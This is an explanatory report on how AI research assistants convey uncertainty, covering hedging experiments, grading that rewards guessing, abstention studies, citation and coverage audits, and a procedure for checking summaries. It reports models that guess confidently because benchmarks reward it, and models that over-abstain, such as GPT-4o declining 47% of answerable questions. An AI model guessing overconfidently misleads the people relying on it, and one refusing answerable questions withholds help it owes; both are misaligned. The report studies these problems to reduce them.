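Hedges helped when the AI was wrong but did some harm when it was right. They did not eliminate overreliance, since people who saw hedged answers still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who never saw its answers. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall results.

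People who saw "I'm not sure" were also more likely to blame the uncertainty on the limits of the AI, while those who saw "It's not clear" more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A research assistant could therefore say "I'm not sure I read this table correctly" when its reading may be wrong, and "The trials had conflicting results" when the evidence is uncertain.

### When lower trust is an improvement

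Li and Aral found that highlighting reduces trust, while Spatharioti and colleagues found that it improves decisions. Both can be true, because users make better decisions when they lose trust in wrong answers rather than right ones.

A survey of average trust could give the same result for a helpful confidence display and a harmful one. For example, a hypothetical summary contains 100 claims, of which 80 are right. Without confidence scores, a reader accepts all 100 and so judges 80 correctly. One display leads the reader to reject 15 of the wrong claims, which raises the number of correct judgements to 95. Another leads the reader to reject 15 of the right claims, which lowers it to 65. The reader accepts 85 claims in both cases.

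Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, but not whether people could tell which statements were correct. Their results can help a company predict how a display will affect its tool's popularity, but they can't show whether the display helps readers avoid mistakes.

The harm from badly placed hedges also grows as tools improve. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, adding hedges at random would change their accuracy on the hedged answers by

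0.9 × (−3.0) + 0.1 × 8.4 = −1.9 percentage points

Hedging breaks even when a tool is right about 74% of the time. Above that accuracy, hedges are worth having only if they fall mostly on wrong answers, so the score behind them needs good discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. People might react differently to a tool they knew was more accurate. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

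### Scores that researchers assigned by hand

Few of these experiments used a real confidence score, and none used a score that came from a research assistant and had been calibrated on its users' questions.

| Study | Where the confidence signal came from | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Researchers put high or low confidence on right and wrong responses alike | Rated one screenshot |
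| Li and Aral | Researchers chose the colours after looking for evidence online | Rated nine answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers put hedges on a random half of the answers | Answered medical questions |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Token probabilities, in a task where low ones usually marked a mistake | Chose between vehicles |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Token probabilities | Estimated the chance that each answer was right |

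Assigning scores by hand is a reasonable way to study how people react to a display, because researchers can show different people the same answer with only the confidence level changed. But this method can't measure how much a calibrated score would help. A display will look less useful than it could be if the scores are random, and more useful if nearly every warning in the task is correct.

The five experiments were also too short to show whether people learn from experience how reliable the color coding is. Someone who uses a research assistant every week could find that claims in red are often wrong, or that they rarely are.

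A better test would use a working research assistant whose developer had already calibrated its scores. Researchers could give people summaries on questions that later systematic reviews have settled, and ask which claims they would repeat in their own work. One group would see no scores, another would see only scores, and a third would see scores with explanations. The researchers would then count the right claims people rejected and the wrong claims they accepted, and record how long people spent checking.

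## Why current tools leave confidence scores out

None of the five tools that Dathe and colleagues checked showed a confidence score, although researchers have had methods for producing one for years. Possible reasons include poor calibration, restricted access to models, grading that rewards guessing, high costs, fear of losing users or being blamed, and a sincere belief that numbers mislead readers.

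The table rates separately whether an obstacle exists and whether it is the reason a company left out a score, because a company may confirm the first without confirming the second. "Documented" means that a company or an experiment has established the point, "indirect" means that known facts suggest it, and "conjecture" means that only argument supports it.

| Proposed reason | Is the obstacle real? | Does it keep scores out? |
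|---|---|---|
| Scores would be badly calibrated | Documented | Indirect |
| Tools can't get the necessary signals from the model | Documented for some models | Indirect |
| Benchmarks reward guessing | Documented | Indirect |
| Repeated sampling costs too much | Documented | Conjecture |
| Visible doubt drives users away | Indirect | Conjecture |
| A wrong answer with a high score brings blame | Conjecture | Conjecture |
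| Readers misunderstand numbers | Documented | Conjecture |

### What OpenAI said about uncertainty

OpenAI came close to explaining why tools leave out confidence scores in February 2025, when it launched deep research, a ChatGPT agent that searches for 5 to 30 minutes before writing a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists "weakness in confidence calibration, often failing to convey uncertainty accurately" among the agent's limitations. FutureSearch evaluated the agent soon after its release and also found that it often gave wrong answers confidently.

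A company that knows this about its own agent has a good reason not to print "90%" next to a claim. But OpenAI didn't say that it had considered a score and decided against one. It expected the weakness to improve quickly, along with formatting errors and slow starts. It also said that the citations and the summary of the agent's thinking made the output easy to verify, but readers still have to work out which claims need verifying.

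Recalibration can correct an overconfident score if the score is generally higher for true claims than for false ones. The overconfidence of search agents therefore explains why a company wouldn't show the raw score a model gives when asked how confident it is. It explains less well why the company wouldn't show a corrected score, although the correction takes expert work.

### A score that Google dropped

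Many research assistants run on another company's model and can use only the signals that company provides. Some companies withhold token probabilities. Google used to provide a score for each citation, which was more directly useful than token probabilities.

When a developer connects a Gemini model to Google Search or to a collection of documents, the answer comes with metadata that link each segment of text to its sources. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a field in these metadata called "confidenceScores", which gives each source attached to a segment a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means more confidence that the source supports the claim.

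Gemini 2.0 and earlier models fill in the confidence score field. Gemini 2.5 and later models leave it empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it but doesn't say why. Google may have found the scores unreliable, or the newer models may attach citations in a way that doesn't produce scores.

At least some developers relied on the scores. In *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store*, Quentin_Lior (2025) complained on Google's developer forum that Gemini 2.0 Flash had stopped returning them on 4 May. The user wanted them to audit answers and filter out weak references. According to later posts in the thread, Google's support team confirmed a bug and fixed it by 19 May. An early version of Gemini 2.5 was still returning scores at the time, so the newer models must have stopped returning them later.

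Google Cloud's *GroundingSupport*, a reference page for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET, still describes the scores without mentioning that newer models omit them. A developer who followed it could build a confidence display that stays blank.

Google's metadata can also contain a score for how likely a web search is to help with a question, which the system uses to decide whether to search. Readers don't see this score or EBSCO's confidence threshold.

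Restricted access can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Google own the models behind their research agents, so they don't depend on another company for these signals. A smaller company can compare each claim with its cited passage using its own entailment model, or buy scores from a supplier such as Cleanlab. When a field like Google's disappears, the smaller company loses its cheapest option.

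### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers train and grade models in ways that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which published its own summary under the same title, so this is partly a developer's account of its own industry. Much of the paper's argument about hallucination also applies to missing confidence scores.

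The problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so it has to have seen the date, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They derive this by comparing writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid:

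error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in judging

The full inequality also subtracts two terms, which are small for facts such as birthdays. So even a model trained on flawless text will make mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They attribute this kind of guessing to how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. For example, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

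Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

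None of these grades depends on a confidence score. A model that answers "B" and one that answers "B, 55% confident" get the same mark, so a developer who spends months on calibration gains nothing on the leaderboard. This missing incentive is indirect evidence that grading helps keep confidence scores out, but a company could still build one if its customers wanted it.

### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

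Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

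| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | Answer |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above 67%.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper in *Nature*, adds an experiment with four frontier models from 2025. The models answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. These are the results for GPT-5, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the two published scores:

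| GPT-5 | Right | Wrong | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 49% | 44% | 0.05 |
| With the safeguard | 42% | 14% | 0.28 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, and most people would consider the version with the safeguard the better assistant. But it would drop by seven points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score.

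When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the results of all four models at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty for a mistake evidently isn't enough to make a model act in line with its chance of being right.

### When "I don't know" has little to do with confidence

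Moon (2026) looked more closely at this problem in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, testing 12 versions of four small open models. The models abstained on 20% of questions when given a stated target of 75%, and on 91% when an added line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

Despite this apparent gain in caution, the models did not abstain more when the target rose. A model that needs 90% confidence to answer should abstain more often than one that needs 50%. With the extra line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

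The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose. Larger models can still stray far from the rule. In an experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the instructions required only 10% confidence to answer. A possible reason comes from *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts that offer rewards for abstaining. According to Moon's summary, models reacted far more to the reward than to the size of the penalty for mistakes.

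A developer can have a separate program, instead of the model, make the decision by comparing a recalibrated score with the target. Moon tried this with P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. At a target of 50%, the program did better than the "I abstain" line when Moon had calibrated P(True) on the same kind of questions used in the test. The program did worse than that line at a target of 75% when Moon calibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another.

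Training has more direct effects than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were rewarded during training for answering "I don't know". Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Too strong an incentive can teach a model to abstain every time, as happened in a case Moon cites.

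Besides benchmarks, human ratings probably contribute to overconfident answers. Companies train models on these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A developer could adopt every penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose and still teach a model to sound certain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats grading and human ratings as complementary explanations, along with a mathematical proof that no language model can be right about every input. Kalai and colleagues reply to such proofs that a model can avoid hallucination by answering the questions it can handle and saying "I don't know" to the rest.

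### How often current models guess

Leading models differ in how often they guess, which suggests that their developers face different incentives or have some choice. The evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The main score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals, as Artificial Analysis explains. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

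Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figures below are from late October 2026, except GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is from November.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
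| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right (an invented figure). The model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains on 16 questions, while the model with a rate of 4% gives about two wrong answers and abstains on 38. Both are 60% accurate, but readers would see far fewer false statements from the second.

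A gap this wide between leading companies suggests that their training choices matter a great deal. Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain it. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, from about September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows much less than any of the four in the table.

A model can achieve a low rate by abstaining too often, even on questions it would have got right, so a low rate doesn't prove good calibration. The test also measures answers given without search, so the rates may differ in a research assistant. Still, at least some companies have evidently decided that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

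### What repeated sampling would cost

Semantic entropy and similar methods need about ten answers to the same question. This is manageable for short answers. It would have been a serious burden for deep research at launch, when OpenAI called the agent "very compute intensive" and limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month. At ten runs per report, those 100 queries would have produced ten reports. Each report would have taken between 50 minutes and five hours if the runs were done one after another.

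OpenAI used repeated runs in its own tests. On GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions, deep research averaged 67.36% with one attempt and 72.57% when OpenAI combined 64 attempts into a consensus answer. Agreement between runs therefore contained useful information, but it took 64 times the work to raise the score by about five percentage points.

The launch limits are nearly two years old, and OpenAI said then that a cheaper version was coming. Asking the model for a number or running a small entailment model was never that expensive. Cost is a plausible reason for leaving out the most demanding kinds of score, but a poor one for leaving out scores altogether.

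### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the best-known commercial argument against AI models admitting uncertainty. Responding to Kalai and colleagues in *The Conversation* in September 2025, he argued that people used to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions.

The 30% is only an illustration. Kalai and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate for pretrained models on certain kinds of facts, which can't be converted into the share of everyday questions a finished product should decline. Xing's argument is also about refusals, but a tool with confidence scores can answer every question and mark the answers it is unsure of, so users still get a best guess.

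Showing uncertainty might also put people off. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting uncertainty lowered users' trust, and a company that saw the same result in its own tests might well drop the feature. But the people Warren and colleagues interviewed objected far more to confident mistakes than to hesitant correct answers. Neither study tracked whether paying customers cancelled.

The first company to show scores would also risk looking worse than its competitors. If two research assistants are right equally often but only one writes "60%" beside its main conclusion, a customer who tries both may decide that the other is better, for much the same reason that an accuracy leaderboard favours the model that guesses. This would discourage each company from going first even if all of them thought scores were a good idea.

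Companies may also leave out confidence scores because they expect models to improve. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, argues that nobody knows whether the errors will go away, and that the answer determines what kind of product to build. A company that expects reliable models within a year has little reason to design a display for unreliable ones. OpenAI was confident that deep research would improve quickly, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Better models can't strengthen weak published evidence, such as three small trials on napping, so even a perfect model would need some way to tell readers that the evidence is weak.

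### Blame and legal duties

Suppose a research assistant misreads a drug dose and displays "95% likely to match the source" next to it. Someone who acts on the mistake can easily quote that number in a complaint. A company promises much less with a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Its lawyers might understandably prefer the notice, though this is conjecture.

The score could also help the company. One in twenty claims scored at 95% should be wrong, and a company whose tests confirmed that rate could show that it had described the risk accurately. If the tool had given the dose a score of 40%, the company could say it had warned the user. Both arguments would depend largely on whether the label explained what the number meant.

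The law puts little pressure on developers to include confidence scores, at least in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. That figure covers the whole tool, like the percentages Elicit publishes, so a provider can comply without scoring individual answers. Most tools that summarise papers are unlikely to count as high-risk, although the category includes systems that help courts research facts and the law.

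### The case against showing a number

A developer might leave out scores partly to avoid giving readers a false sense of precision. The example in Google's documentation, as Quentin_Lior quoted it, gave two sources scores of 0.9541752 and 0.97726375. The digits after the third decimal place are meaningless to a reader, since a developer would have to check roughly 1,000 claims at each level just to have a good chance of confirming that claims scored at 0.977 are right more often than claims scored at 0.954.

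Another worry is that people read "85% confident" in several incompatible ways, as Warren and colleagues' interviews showed. Numbers can also be awkward in ordinary language, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They suggest that a model should instead give the most useful answer it is confident enough in, such as "Sometime in autumn" when it can't name the date. The equivalent for a research assistant would be "may improve memory."

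This is a good way to write, but it doesn't remove the need for a score. The tool still has to estimate its confidence to decide how much to say, and the reader doesn't know what threshold it used. An assistant that includes every claim it rates at least 60% likely and one that requires 95% could produce equally smooth summaries.

When a tool leaves out the number, readers still get an impression of confidence from the prose, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments that impression was too favourable. Most of the objections are to a bare percentage with too many digits, which a developer can avoid. Instead of 0.9541752, the tool could write "The cited trial very probably reports this result" and keep the exact score for anyone who wants to test it.

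## Checking a generated literature summary that has no score

Without a confidence score, readers of a generated literature summary have to estimate its reliability themselves. Published audits show which mistakes are common, so readers can look for those first and then check a random sample of the summary's claims to estimate how many other mistakes remain.

### What audits find in the text

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied 135. The other 168 were debate questions, many slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged whether any of the listed sources supported each one.

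An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided if it did not include statements for both sides. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it also used very confident wording. The table shows results from August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
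| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

(The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini's accurate citations.)

Cautious wording did not guarantee balance. None of Copilot's answers counted as overconfident, but about 95% of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. GPT-5 deep research could give one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same question, so the question's slant affected the answer.

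The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. GPT-5's judgements of support agreed only moderately with human annotators' (correlation 0.62), and GPT-5 also judged its own reports, which scored best. About 15% of the links failed to open, so some statements marked unsupported may have had support behind a paywall. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile, since more than half of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support.

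Newer audits find that most cited papers exist, but many don't fully support the claim they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on unsolved biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% did not support it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and also found that links usually led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest point. Accuracy fell as the models searched more deeply, so summaries from long searches still need checking.

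*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much better results from an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits used different questions and different definitions of support, so readers can't apply one audit's error rate to a new summary.

### How many relevant papers AI searches miss

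Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* using a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covered 102 articles that use the term. In July and August 2026, five tools searched for these articles. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser.

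| Tool | Model | Articles found | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Without the login, the five tools together found 57 articles. Gemini's count was 35, but it listed only 16, so some of the missing articles may be among those it didn't list.

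The task was harder than writing an ordinary summary, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing. But each tool also found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it in depth.

The results after login show that access made a large difference. Some websites also blocked automated requests for free articles. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A reader checking a summary for gaps can therefore start with older and paywalled papers.

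Other studies, mostly of older tools, also found low coverage. *A test-and-learn program to advance information retrieval methods with Artificial Intelligence* (Featherstone, 2026) reports on six projects at Canada's Drug Agency. Searches with a GPT-4 version of Microsoft Copilot found 24% of the wanted studies on average, while the agency's usual searches found 99%. Copilot saved just under two hours per search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises 18 studies of AI search tools. Coverage ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%.

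The same product can also get very different results in different tests. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) found that Elicit Pro retrieved an average of 39.5% of the studies in four published reviews, far below the 95% in Elicit's own later test. The reviews' original searches had found 94.5%. Elicit found some studies that those searches had missed, so it was useful as an addition to them.

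*TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether deep research agents find the papers that experts cite in their surveys. The best agent in the main test, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Three newer agents found up to 25%, mainly because they listed more papers. However, *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out that people also cite papers for reasons other than their topic, such as to credit software. A search that misses those papers hasn't necessarily missed any evidence.

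### How often readers open the sources

Most readers don't open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Many of them probably wanted only a quick answer, so readers of research summaries may check more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users engaged with references more than users of the other chat assistants studied, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

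People may cite a source without opening it. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay with the help of an AI assistant and to cite at least four sources. Those who saw source details in pop-up cards cited an average of 5.4 sources but opened a source to read only 1.2 times. The cards contained a short excerpt, which some people may have considered enough.

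Checking also seems to be a personal habit. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Some people told Warren and colleagues that clicking through to a source felt like too much work.

Displaying uncertainty can help readers focus their checking on wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using one such display clicked links for 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. Without a display, they did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Readers without a score therefore need another way to choose what to check.

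### A checking procedure

The steps below use the invented summary of research on napping and memory as an example. Someone who only needs a general idea of the topic can stop after the third step.

1. **Decide what the summary is for.** A reader who wants to know what researchers have studied can tolerate a wrong sample size. Someone who plans to recommend naps in a care home can't tolerate a wrong conclusion.

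2. **List the claims.** The reader can ask the tool for a table with one claim per row, its source, an exact quotation and a page number, then compare the table with the summary to make sure nothing is missing. Al Kalbani and colleagues found quotations much easier to check in a table than in running text. In their test, every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the cited article. NotebookLM, Google's assistant for uploaded documents, altered 7 of its 101 quotations.

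3. **Open the sources of the most important claims.** These are the claims that would change the reader's decision if they were wrong. For the main claim about napping, the reader should check who took part, what the researchers measured, how large the effect was, and whether the passage reports a result or only a hypothesis.

4. **Sample the remaining claims at random.** The reader numbers them and uses a random number generator to pick 20. Choosing claims that look suspicious is a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to estimate how common they are.

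5. **Search for contrary studies.** The reader should search for "no effect of napping on memory" as well as "benefits of napping". Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, illustrates the danger of a leading request by asking Claude for a review demonstrating that eating eggs is good for hair loss. Claude found no direct evidence and based its case on the nutrients in eggs instead.

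6. **Repeat the query in a new conversation.** Two runs can return very different papers, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of coverage. If the conclusions also differ, the reader should find out which studies caused the difference.

7. **Record the tool, model version, date and exact prompt.** The record should also include whether the tool had library access, and a copy of the output. It is best to write this down during the search, because companies replace their models often.

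Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, show why the last step matters. More than 80% of the distinct citations they got from ChatGPT were invented. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the tests took place in August and September 2024, and some participants hadn't recorded which version they used. A reader who didn't know the test dates could easily assume the result describes current models.

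### What a sample of 20 claims can show

Checking every statement soon becomes impractical. The GPT-5 deep research reports that Venkit and colleagues audited contained about 142 statements on average. At five minutes per statement, checking one report would take almost 12 hours.

Auditors also use samples. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) evaluates deep research systems by sampling up to ten sentences per agent from each example and discarding those that don't need a citation. A reader checking a sample can also leave out sentences that don't need a citation, such as "This section discusses sleep."

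Suppose the reader checks 20 random claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The error rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%. In a report with 200 other claims, that would mean about 28 errors. To lower this upper limit to 5%, the reader would have to check 59 claims without finding an error.

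If three of the 20 claims checked are wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 38%, so a report with 200 claims could contain about 6 to 76 errors. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but three errors are reason enough for the reader to check the other claims before reusing them.

A reader can draw a firmer conclusion about a short summary. If it contains only 40 claims and the reader finds no errors in a random 20, the other 20 probably contain no more than four. If the summary had five or more errors, a random sample of 20 would miss them all less than 3% of the time.

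These calculations assume that the reader recognises every error. They also need a rule for partial support, which was the most common result in *OpenBioRQ*. The safest rule is to count a claim as wrong if adding the missing detail would change its meaning. For example, "napping improves memory in older adults" counts as wrong if the study included only people with insomnia.

The estimate applies only to the claims the reader sampled from. Errors among the important claims from step 3 need a separate count, and neither count includes studies that the search missed.

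### Estimating coverage from two runs

Suppose two runs of the napping query each find 20 relevant papers, and ten papers appear in both. The second run found half of the papers from the first. If it also found half of all relevant papers, its 20 papers are half of the total, which must be about 40:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 20) / 10 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of relevant papers in the two runs, and m is the number that appear in both. Together the runs found 30 different papers, so about ten are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

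The method assumes that the runs are independent and that every paper is equally easy to find. Neither is likely with two runs of the same tool. Suppose there are 80 relevant papers, but 40 of them are behind a paywall the tool can't pass. Each run finds half of the other 40, and ten papers appear in both. The formula gives an estimate of 40 relevant papers, because the paywalled ones couldn't appear in either run.

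*ScholarQuest* (2026) contains a real example, a question about video summarisation for which the benchmark lists 11 relevant papers. One search agent found eight of them, and another found seven of the same eight. The formula estimates the total as 8 × 7 / 7 = 8, which suggests the search is complete, but both agents had missed the same three papers. A third agent found all 11, partly by following citations from papers it had already found.

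The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. The reader should keep searching if it suggests that many papers are missing, but a result of almost none missing may just mean that the tool returns the same accessible papers each time. The estimate can also be too high, for example if the reader counts a preprint and its published version as different papers and so misses an overlap.

A list from another source makes a better comparison. If a systematic review includes 20 trials of napping and the tool found eight of them, its coverage is probably closer to 40% than to the 75% estimated from the two runs. The comparison will be too favourable if the tool used that review to find its papers.

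### Shortcuts that save less work than they seem to

When asked how sure it is, the tool usually gives a number that is too high. Its written assurances are no more reliable. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools where the literature on the Spanish plume agrees, and told them not to claim consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. All three still used unusually strong language, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", which an expert reviewer disputed. Asking which passage supports a claim is more useful, because the reader can check the answer.

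**Asking a second tool** can reveal disagreements and additional papers. In the Spanish plume test, the best tool found 42 articles and all five together found 57. But agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share sources. Booth notes that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, a large index of academic papers. Searching a different database, such as PubMed for medicine, provides a more independent check.

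A second model can also compare claims with their sources if the reader supplies the passages. Its verdicts are still only a guide to what to check first. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another.

**Counting citations** is a poor way to judge a summary's quality. In Venkit and colleagues' audit, You.com's deep research mode listed 57 sources on average, but it left two thirds of them uncited, and three quarters of its relevant statements had no support. Claude Code's synthesis cited 79 of the 102 Spanish plume articles, including all 18 important ones. The other 61 mention the subject only in passing, and a reader couldn't have told the two groups apart by counting citations.

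### What evidence-synthesis organisations ask for

People who produce systematic reviews now have shared rules for using AI. An international group of experts developed the RAISE guidance (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas divides it into three documents. The first contains recommendations for each role, including researchers, tool developers and publishers. The second covers how to build and evaluate AI tools, and the third how to select and use them.

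Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for such reviews, support RAISE in a joint statement (Flemyng et al., 2025). The four organisations hold authors accountable for everything in their review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the results. They also tell authors to be critical of published evaluations and to find out whether a tool does what its maker says.

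HIFA's *Joint statement on responsible use of artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis* also requires authors to show that AI won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review, and requires a human to oversee its use. Authors must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. A tool that decides which napping trials to include makes such a judgement, so they must report its use in the published review.

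According to UBC Wiki, the statement asks tool makers to follow RAISE and publish clear information that helps people decide whether to use a tool. For a research assistant, useful information would include the databases it searches, its coverage on known reviews and its error rate for each task.

The four organisations acknowledge that authors need more guidance on how to justify using AI in a particular review. A team could include its own checks in that justification, for example by reporting that the tool found 18 of 20 known trials and that two reviewers checked every number it extracted.

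### How much checking each use needs

Someone who wants to learn the main terms and debates in a field can use a summary after opening two or three key sources. Booth suggests using AI search tools to find keywords, estimate the size of a literature or prepare for a discussion. Mistakes at this stage do little harm if the reader goes on to read the papers, but they can spread if the reader repeats the summary's claims as established facts.

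A student writing an essay should read every source it cites, or at least the parts that support its argument. An essay with ten references is short enough to check without sampling. Tay goes further in *Why use of new AI enhanced tools that help with literature review*, and would discourage inexperienced undergraduates from using tools that do much of the review for them. Tay has seen first-year students choose an argument and then look for references to support it, which these tools make easier.

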